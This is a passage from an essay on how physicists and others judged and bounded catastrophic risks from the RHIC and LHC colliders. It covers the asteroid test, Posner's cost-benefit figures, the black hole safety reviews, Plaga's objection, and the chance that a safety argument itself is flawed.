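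Another objection is that people climb mountains and smoke, so they do not live as though survival were all that mattered, and perhaps humanity should be equally relaxed about small risks to itself. Kent called this arguable, but answered that public policy counts lives because more people share that value, and hold it more strongly, than most others. Basing policy on something else would require a consensus about what it should be. The comparison with mountaineering is also weak, because climbers choose to take the risk and mostly endanger only themselves.

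### The asteroid test

Some of the people responsible for the colliders preferred to compare the risk with natural ones, and to accept a man-made risk of extinction if it is smaller than those humanity already faces. The usual comparison is with asteroids, because astronomers can estimate how often they hit. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometers across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, a risk of 10⁻⁸ per year. Such an impact would very probably cause mass extinctions, but humans might survive, so he put the risk of human extinction between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per year. The asteroid test therefore permits a man-made risk below about 10⁻⁹ per year. A stricter version requires the risk to be very small compared with that.

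According to Kent, several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed the test as a possible justification for the RHIC bounds, including in a Brookhaven memo of February 2000. Whether RHIC passes the test depends on the bound and the asteroid figure used. Under the supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, RHIC passes if the limit is 10⁻⁸ and narrowly fails if it is 10⁻⁹. It fails either way under the weaker supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which is for strangelets that consume stars slowly.

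The test has some advantages. It gives physicists a limit that they did not invent to suit their own experiment, and it does not require them to put a value on future generations, because a catastrophic asteroid impact would also prevent those generations from existing. It also seems to reflect how people behave, since few worry about asteroids even though humanity has always lived under the threat of them. If a collider adds less risk than asteroids do, it harms humanity's prospects less than they do.

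Kent saw no reason why one risk should excuse another. Everyone now alive will very probably die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by saying that natural deaths far outnumbered the ones it caused. Rees similarly argues that people may resign themselves to natural dangers they can do little about, such as asteroids and natural pollutants, without being obliged to accept avoidable dangers of the same size.

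People could also prevent some asteroid impacts. Rees notes that, given a few years' warning, changing an asteroid's speed by a millimeter per second would make it miss Earth. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit. If people can reduce the natural risk but have not yet done so, its present level may be higher than they are willing to accept.

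Some official standards would not tolerate the risk from asteroids. Prospect's *Rocks in space* describes British guidelines under which an event that happens once in 100,000 years is tolerable if it would kill fewer than 100 people and intolerable if it would kill more than 10,000. The article calls asteroid impacts "super-intolerable" on this scale. Times Higher Education's *Collision course to extinction* reports that the British safety regulator would close a nuclear power station that posed a comparable danger. Both articles are about impacts much more frequent than those that could end humanity, but they weaken the idea that people have knowingly accepted the asteroid risk. Governments were spending very little on it around 2004, about $4 million a year by one estimate, but this may have been neglect rather than acceptance.

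Applied to one project at a time, the test would let a hundred projects each pass at just under 10⁻⁹ per year and together create a risk of about 10⁻⁷, at least ten times the natural one. The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero proposed a version that allows for this, though he did not give it as his reason. His *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (2001) starts from the yearly asteroid risk of 10⁻⁸ and suggests that a man-made risk should be smaller by a factor of ten, a hundred, a thousand or perhaps ten thousand. He would probably approve a worthwhile project if someone reliably guaranteed that its risk was below one in a trillion, or 10⁻¹², per year. Ten thousand such projects running at once would have a smaller combined risk than asteroids.

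Asteroids would also leave the planet in place, whereas strangelets and vacuum decay would not. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom calculated with 99.9 percent confidence that the rate of natural disasters that destroy a planet is at most one per billion years. This bound cannot replace the asteroid limit of 10⁻⁹ per year, even though the numbers match, because it covers dangers that may not exist, while the asteroid figure estimates a known danger. If the natural risk is zero, a man-made risk just below the bound would be entirely new.

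The asteroid test is more useful for rejecting projects than for approving them. A project that fails it may be more dangerous to humanity than the largest natural threat anyone can estimate well, which is a strong reason to stop. But a project that passes with a risk of 10⁻⁹ per year would still cause six expected deaths a year, or 60 over RHIC's planned run, well above the ten or so that Kent thought most people would tolerate.

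### Posner's cost-benefit calculation

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who taught law at the University of Chicago, tried to weigh the risk from RHIC against its benefits in dollars. In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), he valued each life at $50,000. He counted the six billion people then alive and doubled the number to allow for future generations, so extinction would cost

12 × 10⁹ × $50,000 = $600 trillion.

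Parson (2007) reports in *The Big One* that Posner put the chance of a strangelet disaster at 10⁻⁷ per year and the expected loss at $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years when discounted at 3 percent a year. Posner assumed that RHIC's research was worth $250 million a year. Over ten years, discounted at the same rate, this exceeded the collider's cost of $1.7 billion by about $400 million. Subtracting the expected loss from a disaster left a net loss of about $100 million, so by this calculation the collider was not worth the risk.

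Parson showed that small changes in the inputs reverse the result. If the research was worth $200 million a year instead of $250 million, RHIC barely covered its costs even without any danger. Posner himself suspected that its true value might be close to zero. But with the supernova bound of one in 500 million per year, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the collider is again worth building.

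Posner chose his probability as a compromise between the published figures, but those figures were upper bounds, so a number between them is not an estimate of the risk. For *The End of the World As We Know It?*, a 2005 article in the *Harvard Crimson*, Hemel put Posner's case to several Harvard physicists. John Huth, who chaired the physics department, called the risk "for all intents and purposes, zero", and Gary Feldman said that a risk so close to zero made risk-benefit analysis unhelpful. Hemel also took the one-in-ten-million probability to cover the whole decade, which gives 600 expected deaths. Treating it as a yearly probability fits the $500 million loss and gives about 6,000 expected deaths over the decade.

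The value of $50,000 per life matters even more. Economists usually value a life in a rich country at several million dollars, based on what people pay to avoid small risks and the extra pay they want for dangerous jobs. Posner divided the usual value by about a hundred for any risk below one in a million, arguing that people tend to ignore such small risks. The philosopher Peter Singer called this "bizarre", but Hemel found it rather intuitive, because people eventually stop paying for slightly better seat belts.

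Parson found none of Posner's reasons persuasive. The amount people pay to avoid a risk already falls in proportion to the risk, even though they value their lives just as much. People also tend to overestimate tiny risks when the danger is unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreadful, as extinction would be. With a more conventional value of life, the loss from extinction would be 40 to 100 times larger, which would raise Posner's expected loss to between $20 billion and $50 billion, far more than RHIC's benefits.

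Posner's figures also imply a limit on acceptable risk, although he was not trying to set one. RHIC's expected loss equals its $400 million gain at a risk of about 8 × 10⁻⁸ per year, which amounts to nearly 500 expected deaths a year. With conventional values of life, the break-even risk falls to between 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, close to the limit set by the asteroid test.

| Basis of the limit | Highest acceptable risk per year | Expected deaths per year among 6 billion people |
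|---|---|---|
| Break-even for RHIC on Posner's figures | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | nearly 500 |
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ | 6 |
| Calogero | 10⁻¹² | 0.006 |
| Kent, from radiation policy | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000006 |
| Kent, counting future lives | 10⁻²² | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |

Posner and Kent disagree mainly about how to count lives. Posner valued a life lost through a tiny risk at about a hundredth of the usual amount, a discount that Kent's principle rules out. To account for future generations, Posner added six billion lives, while Kent added 10¹⁷. If Posner had used Kent's number, the break-even risk would have been about 10⁻¹⁴ per year, even at $50,000 per life.

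Parson thought that calculations like Posner's help to frame the question but cannot answer it, even with better numbers. The only evident way to limit the danger from colliders is to close or restrict a field of research, and people's views on that depend on whether they see the pursuit of fundamental knowledge as noble or reckless. He seems too pessimistic about the calculations, which at least show how much the result depends on the value placed on a life. If the risk is at the supernova bound and Posner's figure for the benefits is right, RHIC easily passes a cost-benefit test at $50,000 per life, roughly breaks even at $2 million and fails at $5 million. But Parson was right that the choice is collective, since nobody can opt out of the risk.

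### Who may accept the risk for everyone else

A surgeon needs a patient's consent before a risky operation, but physicists cannot ask six billion people for permission. If they needed everyone's consent, a single refusal would stop the experiment. The same rule would stop air travel, since planes sometimes crash into people on the ground who never agreed to the risk. Societies therefore allow some risks without individual consent, but it is difficult to say which ones they should allow.

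Some moral philosophers judge a policy by the strongest objection that any one person could make, rather than by the sum of everyone's objections. By this standard, RHIC looks easy to justify. At the supernova bound, each person faces at most a one-in-50-million chance of death over ten years, far less than the risks people routinely impose on each other by driving. But this standard counts each death separately and leaves out the end of humanity, which would be a further loss on top of the individual deaths.

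The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a different condition, that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition because the people it endangers usually benefit from living in a society with cars. It is harder to show that a collider meets it. Its results are open to everyone, but a farmer in a poor country bears the same risk as a physicist on Long Island and can expect to benefit much less from the research.

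Calogero asked whether it was fair that most of the world's people had no say in disputes about RHIC's safety. American institutions would decide them because American taxpayers had paid for the collider. He had also heard that France, not Switzerland, would make the final decision on a dangerous experiment at CERN because the Swiss might hold a referendum. He called this gossip and did not know whether it was true.

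Calogero wanted scientists to have the main influence on such decisions, rather than have the public decide directly, because many people find arguments about tiny probabilities hard to follow. He thought CERN's leadership should decide about its own experiments. His conditions were that reviewers should have no interest in the experiment going ahead and should start work before a laboratory has spent so much that cancellation becomes very difficult. He also wanted a "blue team" to assess the danger objectively while a "red team" tried to prove that the experiment was dangerous. He thought that blue teams had done all the RHIC studies so far, and that the concern to reassure the public had sometimes made the studies less candid. He said he would be disturbed if less than a few percent of the cost of the experiment had gone into studying its risks.

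Calogero was not seriously worried about RHIC itself, but it bothered him that colleagues dismissed the question with jokes, even though some of them insisted that biologists needed outside supervision for their genetic experiments. He feared that scientists who suppressed doubts to avoid alarming the public would make mistakes and deserve to lose its trust.

Rees likewise told Carroll that an independent group with no stake in the experiment should check its safety, although he did not worry about accelerators at all. He pointed out that designers of nuclear power stations must show that the chance of a meltdown is below one in a million per year. For a threat to the whole Earth, he thought people could properly ask for one in a billion or one in a trillion, but he doubted that scientists could honestly promise this. If a congressional committee asked him whether the chance that he was wrong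 was really below one in a billion, he would be uncomfortable saying yes.

Posner wanted people other than scientists to share control of science. The Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe* supports his idea of a public panel of experts and adds that all the panel's meetings should be open. Kent wanted people to agree on limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, in debates that include experts with no stake in it. He did not expect everyone to settle on a single number, but a limit chosen in advance would at least stop a laboratory from calculating its risk first and then deciding that the result was small enough.

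Any such limit also depends on how many people may take risks of that size. Calogero meant his one in a trillion for large, expensive projects, which are few and easy to supervise. If each of six billion people took a separate risk of that size every year, the combined risk would be about 0.6 percent a year, and a catastrophe would occur after about 170 years on average. He warned that humanity would be unlikely to last many more centuries if everyone had the right to take such risks. He was most concerned about fields such as molecular biology and genetic engineering, where a few people with modest equipment might cause a global disaster.

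## The LHC reviews of black hole risk

In 1999 the Brookhaven reviewers could dismiss black holes quickly, because ordinary gravity is far too weak for a RHIC collision to form one. That argument was not enough for the LHC, because some theories implied that gravity might become strong at the energies it would reach. CERN designed the LHC to collide protons at 14 trillion electron volts (TeV), about 70 times the energy at which individual protons and neutrons collided in RHIC's gold collisions.

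In these theories, space has extra dimensions that are too small for anyone to have noticed. Gravity spreads into them but the other forces do not, which would explain why gravity seems so weak. At distances smaller than the extra dimensions, the gravity between two particles would increase much faster than Newton's law predicts as they approached each other. Two quarks inside colliding protons might then pass close enough to form a black hole as heavy as several thousand protons. In 2001 the physicists Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg calculated that the LHC might make about one a second.

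Many physicists were excited that the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and lose mass, and that small ones do so fastest. A microscopic black hole should vanish almost at once in a burst of particles. Nobody had observed Hawking radiation, and Dimopoulos and Landsberg proposed using the bursts to test Hawking's theory. But because the LHC might test whether black holes evaporate, its safety case could not depend on evaporation alone.

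### The reports of 2003 and 2008

CERN's first review, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), covered the proposed dangers in 14 pages. Only one of its six authors worked at CERN. They found "no basis for any conceivable threat", and their argument about black holes relied on Hawking radiation, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

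*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the LHC dispute, argues that the physicist William Unruh's writings weakened this case. Unruh called Hawking's derivation "nonsense" because it applies a theory under conditions where physicists know the theory is wrong. He still thought the effect was "almost certainly right", since models using sound waves in fluids show something very similar. His doubts were therefore a reason to look for further evidence of safety, but little reason to expect stable black holes.

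In 2007, after questions from journalists and the public, CERN set up the LHC Safety Assessment Group. Its report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), confirmed the 2003 conclusion. For black holes, it drew on a much longer paper, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008). Michelangelo Mangano was a member of the safety group. Steven Giddings, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, had helped develop the idea that colliders might make black holes.

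*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* points out that the safety argument kept changing. In 2003 physicists relied on the claim that black holes would evaporate, and in 2008 they relied on several arguments. This suggests that the earlier assurances were too confident, since each needed more support within a few years. But in 2008 physicists directly addressed the weakness in the 2003 argument by considering what would happen if Hawking were wrong and black holes did not evaporate.

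The group was less independent than its predecessor. *The Black Hole Case* describes all five members as physicists from CERN's Theory Division. The report's title page lists one of them, Igor Tkachev, at a Russian institute, but an earlier version also gave him a CERN affiliation. CERN's governing council therefore asked for an outside opinion. Braun-Munzinger, Cavalli-Sforza and three colleagues, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined both the report and the paper and endorsed the reasoning in *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. All 20 members of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then approved the conclusion, according to the CERN Courier.

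This fell short of the procedure Calogero had wanted, in which reviewers start early and a red team tries to prove the danger. When CERN's council received the report in June 2008, the laboratory expected to inject its first protons in August, according to Physics World. John Ellis, one of the group's members, said in 2010 that there had been no scientific motivation for the reviews and called them a "foregone conclusion". A reviewer who thinks so may not look hard for trouble, but Giddings and Mangano did look, and they found that the most popular argument for the LHC's safety failed in one case.

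### Why the Earth's survival is not enough

The popular argument for the LHC's safety was based on cosmic rays. Ellis and colleagues calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had struck the Earth since it formed. About 10¹⁷ proton collisions were due to occur in each of the LHC's two largest detectors. Cosmic rays had therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs on the Earth, a billion on the Sun and 10³¹ in the visible universe.

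Differences in speed complicate the comparison with cosmic rays, as they did for strangelets on the Moon. A black hole from the LHC could emerge slowly, but one made by a cosmic ray would travel at almost the speed of light. If it had no electric charge, it would interact with matter only through gravity and would collide with about one particle while passing through the Earth. Giddings and Mangano estimated that slowing it down would take roughly 3 million kilometers of matter as dense as the Earth, more than 200 times the planet's diameter. Neither the Earth nor the Sun could stop it.

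Most black holes from the LHC would also escape into space, because they would be moving faster than the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometers per second. A small fraction might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. So the Earth could have survived billions of years of cosmic rays without ever trapping a neutral black hole, and still trap one from the LHC.

### Evaporation and electric charge

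Giddings and Mangano thought this danger extremely hypothetical, because a black hole should decay long before it could settle anywhere. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conserved quantity, such as electric charge, prevents it. Ordinary particles could carry away any conserved quantity held by a black hole that forms from quarks, so the black hole should decay, on a natural timescale of about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. This argument does not depend on the details of Hawking's derivation.

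They then supposed that black holes do not decay. Quarks have electric charge, so most of the black holes would start out charged. A charged object loses energy to the electrons and nuclei it passes, and physicists have measured this loss for many particles. The Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV, half the LHC's maximum, and the Sun would stop those of well over 100 TeV. Both would have collected great numbers of them over billions of years, yet neither has been destroyed.

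A black hole could be dangerous without having left this evidence only if it lost its charge and did not evaporate. Theory predicts that black holes lose their charge because the strong electric field around them creates pairs of particles, and one of each pair carries charge away. This process, called the Schwinger mechanism, relies on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, through which black holes are expected to evaporate. The link strengthens the safety case, because if those principles were wrong, the black hole would probably keep its charge, and the Sun's survival would show that it was harmless.

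Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge but do not evaporate, though they could not strictly exclude one. The Schwinger mechanism, by which black holes would lose charge, operates outside the horizon (the surface beyond which nothing can return), while Hawking radiation involves the horizon itself. An unknown mistake about horizons might therefore affect only the prediction of Hawking radiation.

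### How fast a black hole would grow

If a stable, neutral black hole settled inside the Earth, its growth would depend mainly on the number and size of the extra dimensions. At first it would be much smaller than an atom, and it could swallow a nucleus only by pulling harder than the electrical forces that hold the nucleus in place. It could do this fairly easily within the range where extra dimensions strengthen gravity. Beyond that range, gravity is as weak as usual, so growth would be very slow. More extra dimensions generally mean a shorter range, and so slower growth.

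For the Earth, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest black hole growth they could justify. For example, they treated the Earth as a fluid that falls freely inward, although much of it is solid. For dense stars, they instead assumed the slowest growth.

| Extra dimensions | Shortest time to endanger the Earth | Time to destroy a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most dangerous version) | about 300,000 years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
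| 2 | tens of thousands of years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 3 | 6 to 80 billion years | up to 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 4 or more | about 100 billion years | up to about 10 million years (neutron star) |

With four or more extra dimensions, a black hole would still weigh only about 100,000 tonnes after 100 billion years. The Sun will burn out in about five billion years, long before such a black hole could threaten the Earth. Three extra dimensions are also safe, though only just at the lower end of the range of calculated times. With one or two, the times were, in the paper's words, "too short to provide comfortable constraints". Theory made these cases very unlikely, but nothing about the Earth or the Sun ruled them out.

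### Eight white dwarfs

Giddings and Mangano considered white dwarfs because these stars are dense enough to stop a fast, neutral black hole. A white dwarf is the burned-out core of a star, with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, white dwarfs would trap the black holes and disappear.

Light white dwarfs are unsuitable because the black holes might pass through them. If space has two extra dimensions, even a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun has only about twice the matter needed to stop the heaviest black holes the LHC could make. Strongly magnetic white dwarfs are also unsuitable, because their fields bend the paths of approaching cosmic rays so sharply that the rays radiate away most of their energy before they reach the surface. Giddings and Mangano therefore searched astronomers' surveys for white dwarfs with roughly the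 Sun's mass or more, weak magnetic fields and an age of at least 100 million years, and listed eight examples.

Four of the eight white dwarfs are between 1 and 2.5 billion years old, and the others are about 100 to 150 million. Astronomers work out these ages from how far the stars have cooled. The mass of the oldest was in some doubt, because another measurement gave a lower value. Giddings and Mangano calculated that a black hole would consume a white dwarf about 19,000 times faster than it would consume the Earth. A black hole that needed five billion years to destroy the Earth would therefore destroy a white dwarf in about 260,000 years. Even the youngest of the eight, at about 100 million years old, have lasted nearly 400 times as long as that.

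Enough cosmic rays capable of producing black holes must also have hit the stars. In the worst case, all the most energetic cosmic rays are iron nuclei, which divide their energy among 56 protons and neutrons, so each particle collides with less energy. Even then, a suitable white dwarf would have trapped more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. If more energy is assumed to escape when a black hole forms, the number is still over 100 in 50 million years.

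Neutron stars are far denser than white dwarfs and would stop any of these black holes, including those in theories with four or more extra dimensions. But their magnetic fields are at least a hundred million times stronger than the Earth's, which keeps out nearly all the cosmic rays energetic enough to make black holes. Giddings and Mangano found two ways that black holes could still get into neutron stars. Some neutron stars have a companion star, and cosmic rays that hit the companion could make neutral black holes that fly on into the neutron star unaffected by its field. This would produce enough black holes for the argument only if a fair share of the cosmic rays are protons. Neutrinos, which have no charge, could also reach the neutron star's surface and make black holes there, but in 2008 nobody had measured how many neutrinos of such high energy there are. Because the neutron star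 evidence depended on these further assumptions, the safety argument for the dangerous cases had to rely on white dwarfs.

### Plaga's objection

In August 2008, weeks before the LHC's first beam, the physicist Rainer Plaga published *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*. He objected that Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes that evaporate at once and black holes that never radiate, not the cases in between. He did not dispute their calculations.

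In the usual theory, a black hole radiates less as it gets heavier. Plaga used a different model, by the physicists Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, in which a small black hole radiates very weakly at first and more strongly as it grows. In his example, a trapped black hole reaches a mass of about one kilogram within a few thousandths of a second. By then its radiation pushes back the surrounding matter so hard that the hole stops growing and turns everything it swallows into energy. It would radiate 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equivalent to about 12 megatons of TNT every second. Plaga expected such a black hole to cause catastrophic heating and earthquakes if it was deep in the Earth, and to be like a large nuclear explosion next to the collider if it was near the surface.

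Such a black hole would add only about one ten-thousandth to the energy a white dwarf already gives off as it cools, and would take far longer than the age of the universe to consume the star. The survival of white dwarfs therefore provides no reassurance in this scenario.

In *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano replied that Plaga had overstated the radiated power by a factor of 10²³. The radiation from a black hole depends on its radius, and one as wide as Plaga's would emit about a ten-millionth of a watt. They argued that he had used a formula for ordinary four-dimensional black holes (three dimensions of space and one of time), which for the same mass are many trillions of times narrower and therefore much hotter. His result also contradicted his premise that black holes radiate less than Hawking predicted, because it had them radiating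 far more.

Plaga answered that he had followed Casadio and Harms, and that his critics were just insisting on the usual theory. This explains where his formula came from but does not remove the inconsistency. The formula still takes its scale from the brightness of an ordinary black hole far smaller than the one he described. If the black hole actually radiates negligible power, nothing stops it from growing, and it becomes the kind that the survival of white dwarfs rules out. In 2009 Casadio and Harms, with a colleague, also concluded that their model did not lead to catastrophic growth. Plaga replied that they had reached this conclusion by leaving out some parameter values that experiments still allowed.

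Plaga's other objection was simpler, and the reply did not address it. Giddings and Mangano had assumed that the lightest black holes have at least three times the mass at which gravity becomes strong, because nobody can reliably calculate how black holes behave below that. Plaga pointed out that lighter ones might still form. If they interacted more weakly than expected, they might pass through white dwarfs as easily as through the Earth. He noted that with two extra dimensions, a tenfold weaker interaction would be more than enough to defeat the argument. This is a real gap, although a disaster would also require that such black holes neither evaporate nor keep their charge.

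Plaga claimed there was a "definite residual risk", but he gave no probability for it either. He proposed that CERN raise the collision energy by a factor of about two at a time, check for signs of danger before each increase, and program its detectors to look for them. The LHC's computers would record only about one collision in ten million. These measures might have detected an unexpected kind of black hole early, but they would not have helped if the first one to stay in the Earth was already dangerous.

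### A conclusion without a probability

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety group wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". Neither document gives an estimate of the risk or an upper bound on it.

There were good reasons to avoid giving a figure. The reviewers of RHIC had published numbers that critics turned into tens of thousands of expected deaths, although the true risk was probably zero. The risk from the LHC is also harder to quantify. The RHIC bounds allowed for an unknown chance that any one collision makes a strangelet, whereas physicists can calculate the number of black holes from theory once they know how strong gravity is. But the theory itself may be wrong, and no record of past trials can settle that, so any figure would be a degree of belief. Giddings and Mangano instead reported that most physicists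 considered strong gravity at LHC energies "somewhat unlikely" and a failure of black holes to evaporate "exceedingly improbable, if not impossible".

Readers can attach very different numbers to such words. Suppose one reader gives strong gravity a chance of one in ten, the failure of evaporation one in 10,000, the loss of charge one in 100 and a flaw in the white dwarf argument one in 1,000. Multiplied together, these give a risk of 10⁻¹⁰, or 10⁻¹¹ per year over ten years of running. Another reader might choose one in ten, one in a million, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and get 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Both could agree with every sentence in the paper, yet the risk would be above Calogero's limit of 10⁻¹² per year for the first reader and far below it for the second. "Of any significance" also implies a limit below which a risk doesn't matter, but nobody said what it was.

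Putting a number on the risk would also have shown how little the most quotable comparison proves. Ellis and colleagues wrote that nature had conducted about 100,000 LHC programs on the Earth "and the planet still exists". By the rule of three, this shows only that the risk from one program is below about 3 × 10⁻⁵. With 6.7 billion people alive in 2008, that bound is consistent with up to 200,000 expected deaths. Using the billion programs on the Sun instead lowers the expected deaths to at most about 20. The much larger count for the whole universe is more reassuring, but it applies only to disasters that astronomers would have seen.

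The group could have published a rough range for each step of the argument and labeled it as opinion. Outsiders could then have seen which step the conclusion depended on most and argued about that one. The ranges would still have had to allow for mistakes in the argument itself, a problem that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg discussed the same year.

### What the LHC has found

Physicists have found no black holes at the LHC. *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) reports the latest search, which used collisions that one of the two largest detectors recorded between 2016 and 2018 at an energy of 13 TeV. An evaporating black hole would throw out many energetic particles in all directions. The physicists saw no more such events than ordinary processes produce. With 95 percent confidence, they excluded black holes lighter than 8.4 to 11.4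 TeV, depending on the model, which extends the previous limits by 1 to 1.6 TeV. A black hole's mass cannot exceed the energy of the collision that makes it, so under these models the LHC could produce black holes in only a narrow range of masses.

The search is less informative about stable black holes, the dangerous kind, because nearly all the models assume that black holes evaporate into particles the detector can see. A stable, neutral black hole would escape without producing a burst of particles. The CMS physicists included a model in which a black hole evaporates only partly and leaves a stable remnant, but the limits for that model were weaker because less of the energy was visible. The result is still relevant to safety because it makes strong gravity at LHC energies less likely, and every black hole disaster requires that.

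The Earth's survival since the LHC began high-energy collisions in 2010 is evidence against Plaga's scenario, in which a trapped black hole reaches full power in a fraction of a second. It is almost no evidence against the slow growth that Giddings and Mangano studied, which would take at least tens of thousands of years.

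## The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Giddings and Mangano concluded that black holes at the LHC posed no significant risk. That conclusion is correct if their argument was sound, but they could not allow for mistakes they had failed to notice. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord and colleagues argued that when a calculated risk is very small, the chance of such a mistake can matter far more than the calculated risk.

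Kent had made a similar point about RHIC in 2000. In everyday research, he wrote, physicists often dismiss a hypothesis that has at most a 1 percent chance of being right, and science would slow down if they didn't. But when they are trying to rule out the end of the world, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high".

### From one in a billion to one in a million

Suppose that scientists study an experiment and report a one-in-a-billion chance that it will cause a catastrophe. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe occurs, and let *A* mean that the scientists' argument is sound. They have calculated P(*X* | *A*), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to run the experiment needs P(*X*), the probability of a catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound.

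The argument must be either sound or flawed, so the total probability is the sum of two products:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The total risk of catastrophe is the sum of two parts. The first is the reported risk multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound, and the second is the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

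Ord and colleagues supposed that the argument looks very solid and has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. They also supposed that even if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Then

P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

Allowing for the possibility that the safety argument is wrong raises the risk to about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the scientists reported. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

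Even if the scientists had calculated a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the overall chance of catastrophe would still be about one in a million. The same would be true if they had declared the catastrophe impossible, as Bethe did for the ignition of the atmosphere. P(*X* | *A*) would then be zero, but the product for a flawed argument would not change. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument were still one in a thousand, meeting Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ would require the chance of a flaw to be at most one in a trillion.

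### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divided argument errors into three kinds. The background theory may be inadequate, the model that applies it to the case may leave out something important, or somebody may get the sums wrong. An argument is sound only if it avoids all three, so

P(*A*) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

If the theory has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and the model and the calculation each have a one in 1,000 chance, the argument has about a one in 500 chance of being flawed.

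"Probing the Improbable" includes among its examples of calculation errors NASA's 1999 loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft, which happened because a contractor's software used imperial units and NASA's software used metric ones. Its main example of a model error is the Castle Bravo bomb test. The bomb's designers understood nuclear reactions well but left lithium-7 out of their model.

"Probing the Improbable" uses Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth as its example of a theory error. Kelvin calculated how long a molten Earth would have taken to cool and got between 20 and 40 million years, when the true age is about 4.5 billion. The paper attributes the mistake to radioactivity, which heats the Earth and had not yet been discovered. But adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation hardly changes the answer. His error was mainly in his model, which assumed that heat travels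 through the Earth's interior only by conduction, as it does through solid rock. In 1895, before the discovery of radioactivity, the engineer John Perry pointed out that moving material inside the Earth would carry heat too, which would make the estimated age much greater, but most scientists ignored him.

The collider debates provide a better example of a weakness in theory. In 1999 Wilczek assured readers of *Scientific American* that accelerators could not make black holes. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind his argument. The argument was therefore weaker than it looked, although Wilczek may have been right, since the LHC has still found no black holes.

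### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues used retractions, the formal withdrawal of published papers, to estimate how often scientific arguments are flawed. In a large database of biomedical research, journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 100 and 1,000 in 100,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues considered this a minimum, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

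Retractions have since become much more common. In *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that journals and conferences had retracted 0.12 percent of the papers published in 2021, and that the rate had doubled about every five and a half years since 1992. That share is just inside the range the statistical model predicted.

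The reasons for retraction have changed, however. Ord and colleagues relied on a study of papers retracted between 1982 and 2002, which attributed 62 percent of the retractions to honest mistakes. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* cites several later studies that attribute between 64 and 76 percent to misconduct. If only a third of today's retractions are for honest mistakes, about 4 in 10,000 papers are retracted for that reason. This rate is more relevant to a collider review, where plagiarism and fake peer review are not the main worry.

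Ord and colleagues used drug dosing in hospitals as evidence of how often people get simple arithmetic wrong. Staff made some kind of error in about 5 percent of cases and got the dose wrong in 1 to 2 percent, even though a patient's life could depend on it. Physicists are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but Ord and colleagues doubted that physicists were many orders of magnitude more reliable, and suggested an error rate of about one in a thousand per simple calculation.

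They then considered the supernova bound for RHIC, which took Dar and colleagues about 30 steps to derive. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far larger than the bound itself, 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. But as the Brookhaven reviewers argued, an error that invalidated the bound would not make strangelets any more likely.

The collider literature suggests that small mistakes are much more common than one in a thousand. Kent caught both groups of RHIC reviewers misstating what their bounds meant, but he had mistakenly doubled one of the Brookhaven bounds in his own published paper. He corrected it in 2015, after the legal scholar Eric Johnson queried the figure, and made his arithmetic slip about the Moon in that correction. None of these mistakes showed that RHIC was dangerous. The formula requires the rate of mistakes that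 could overturn a conclusion, which is harder to measure.

### Observers on lucky planets

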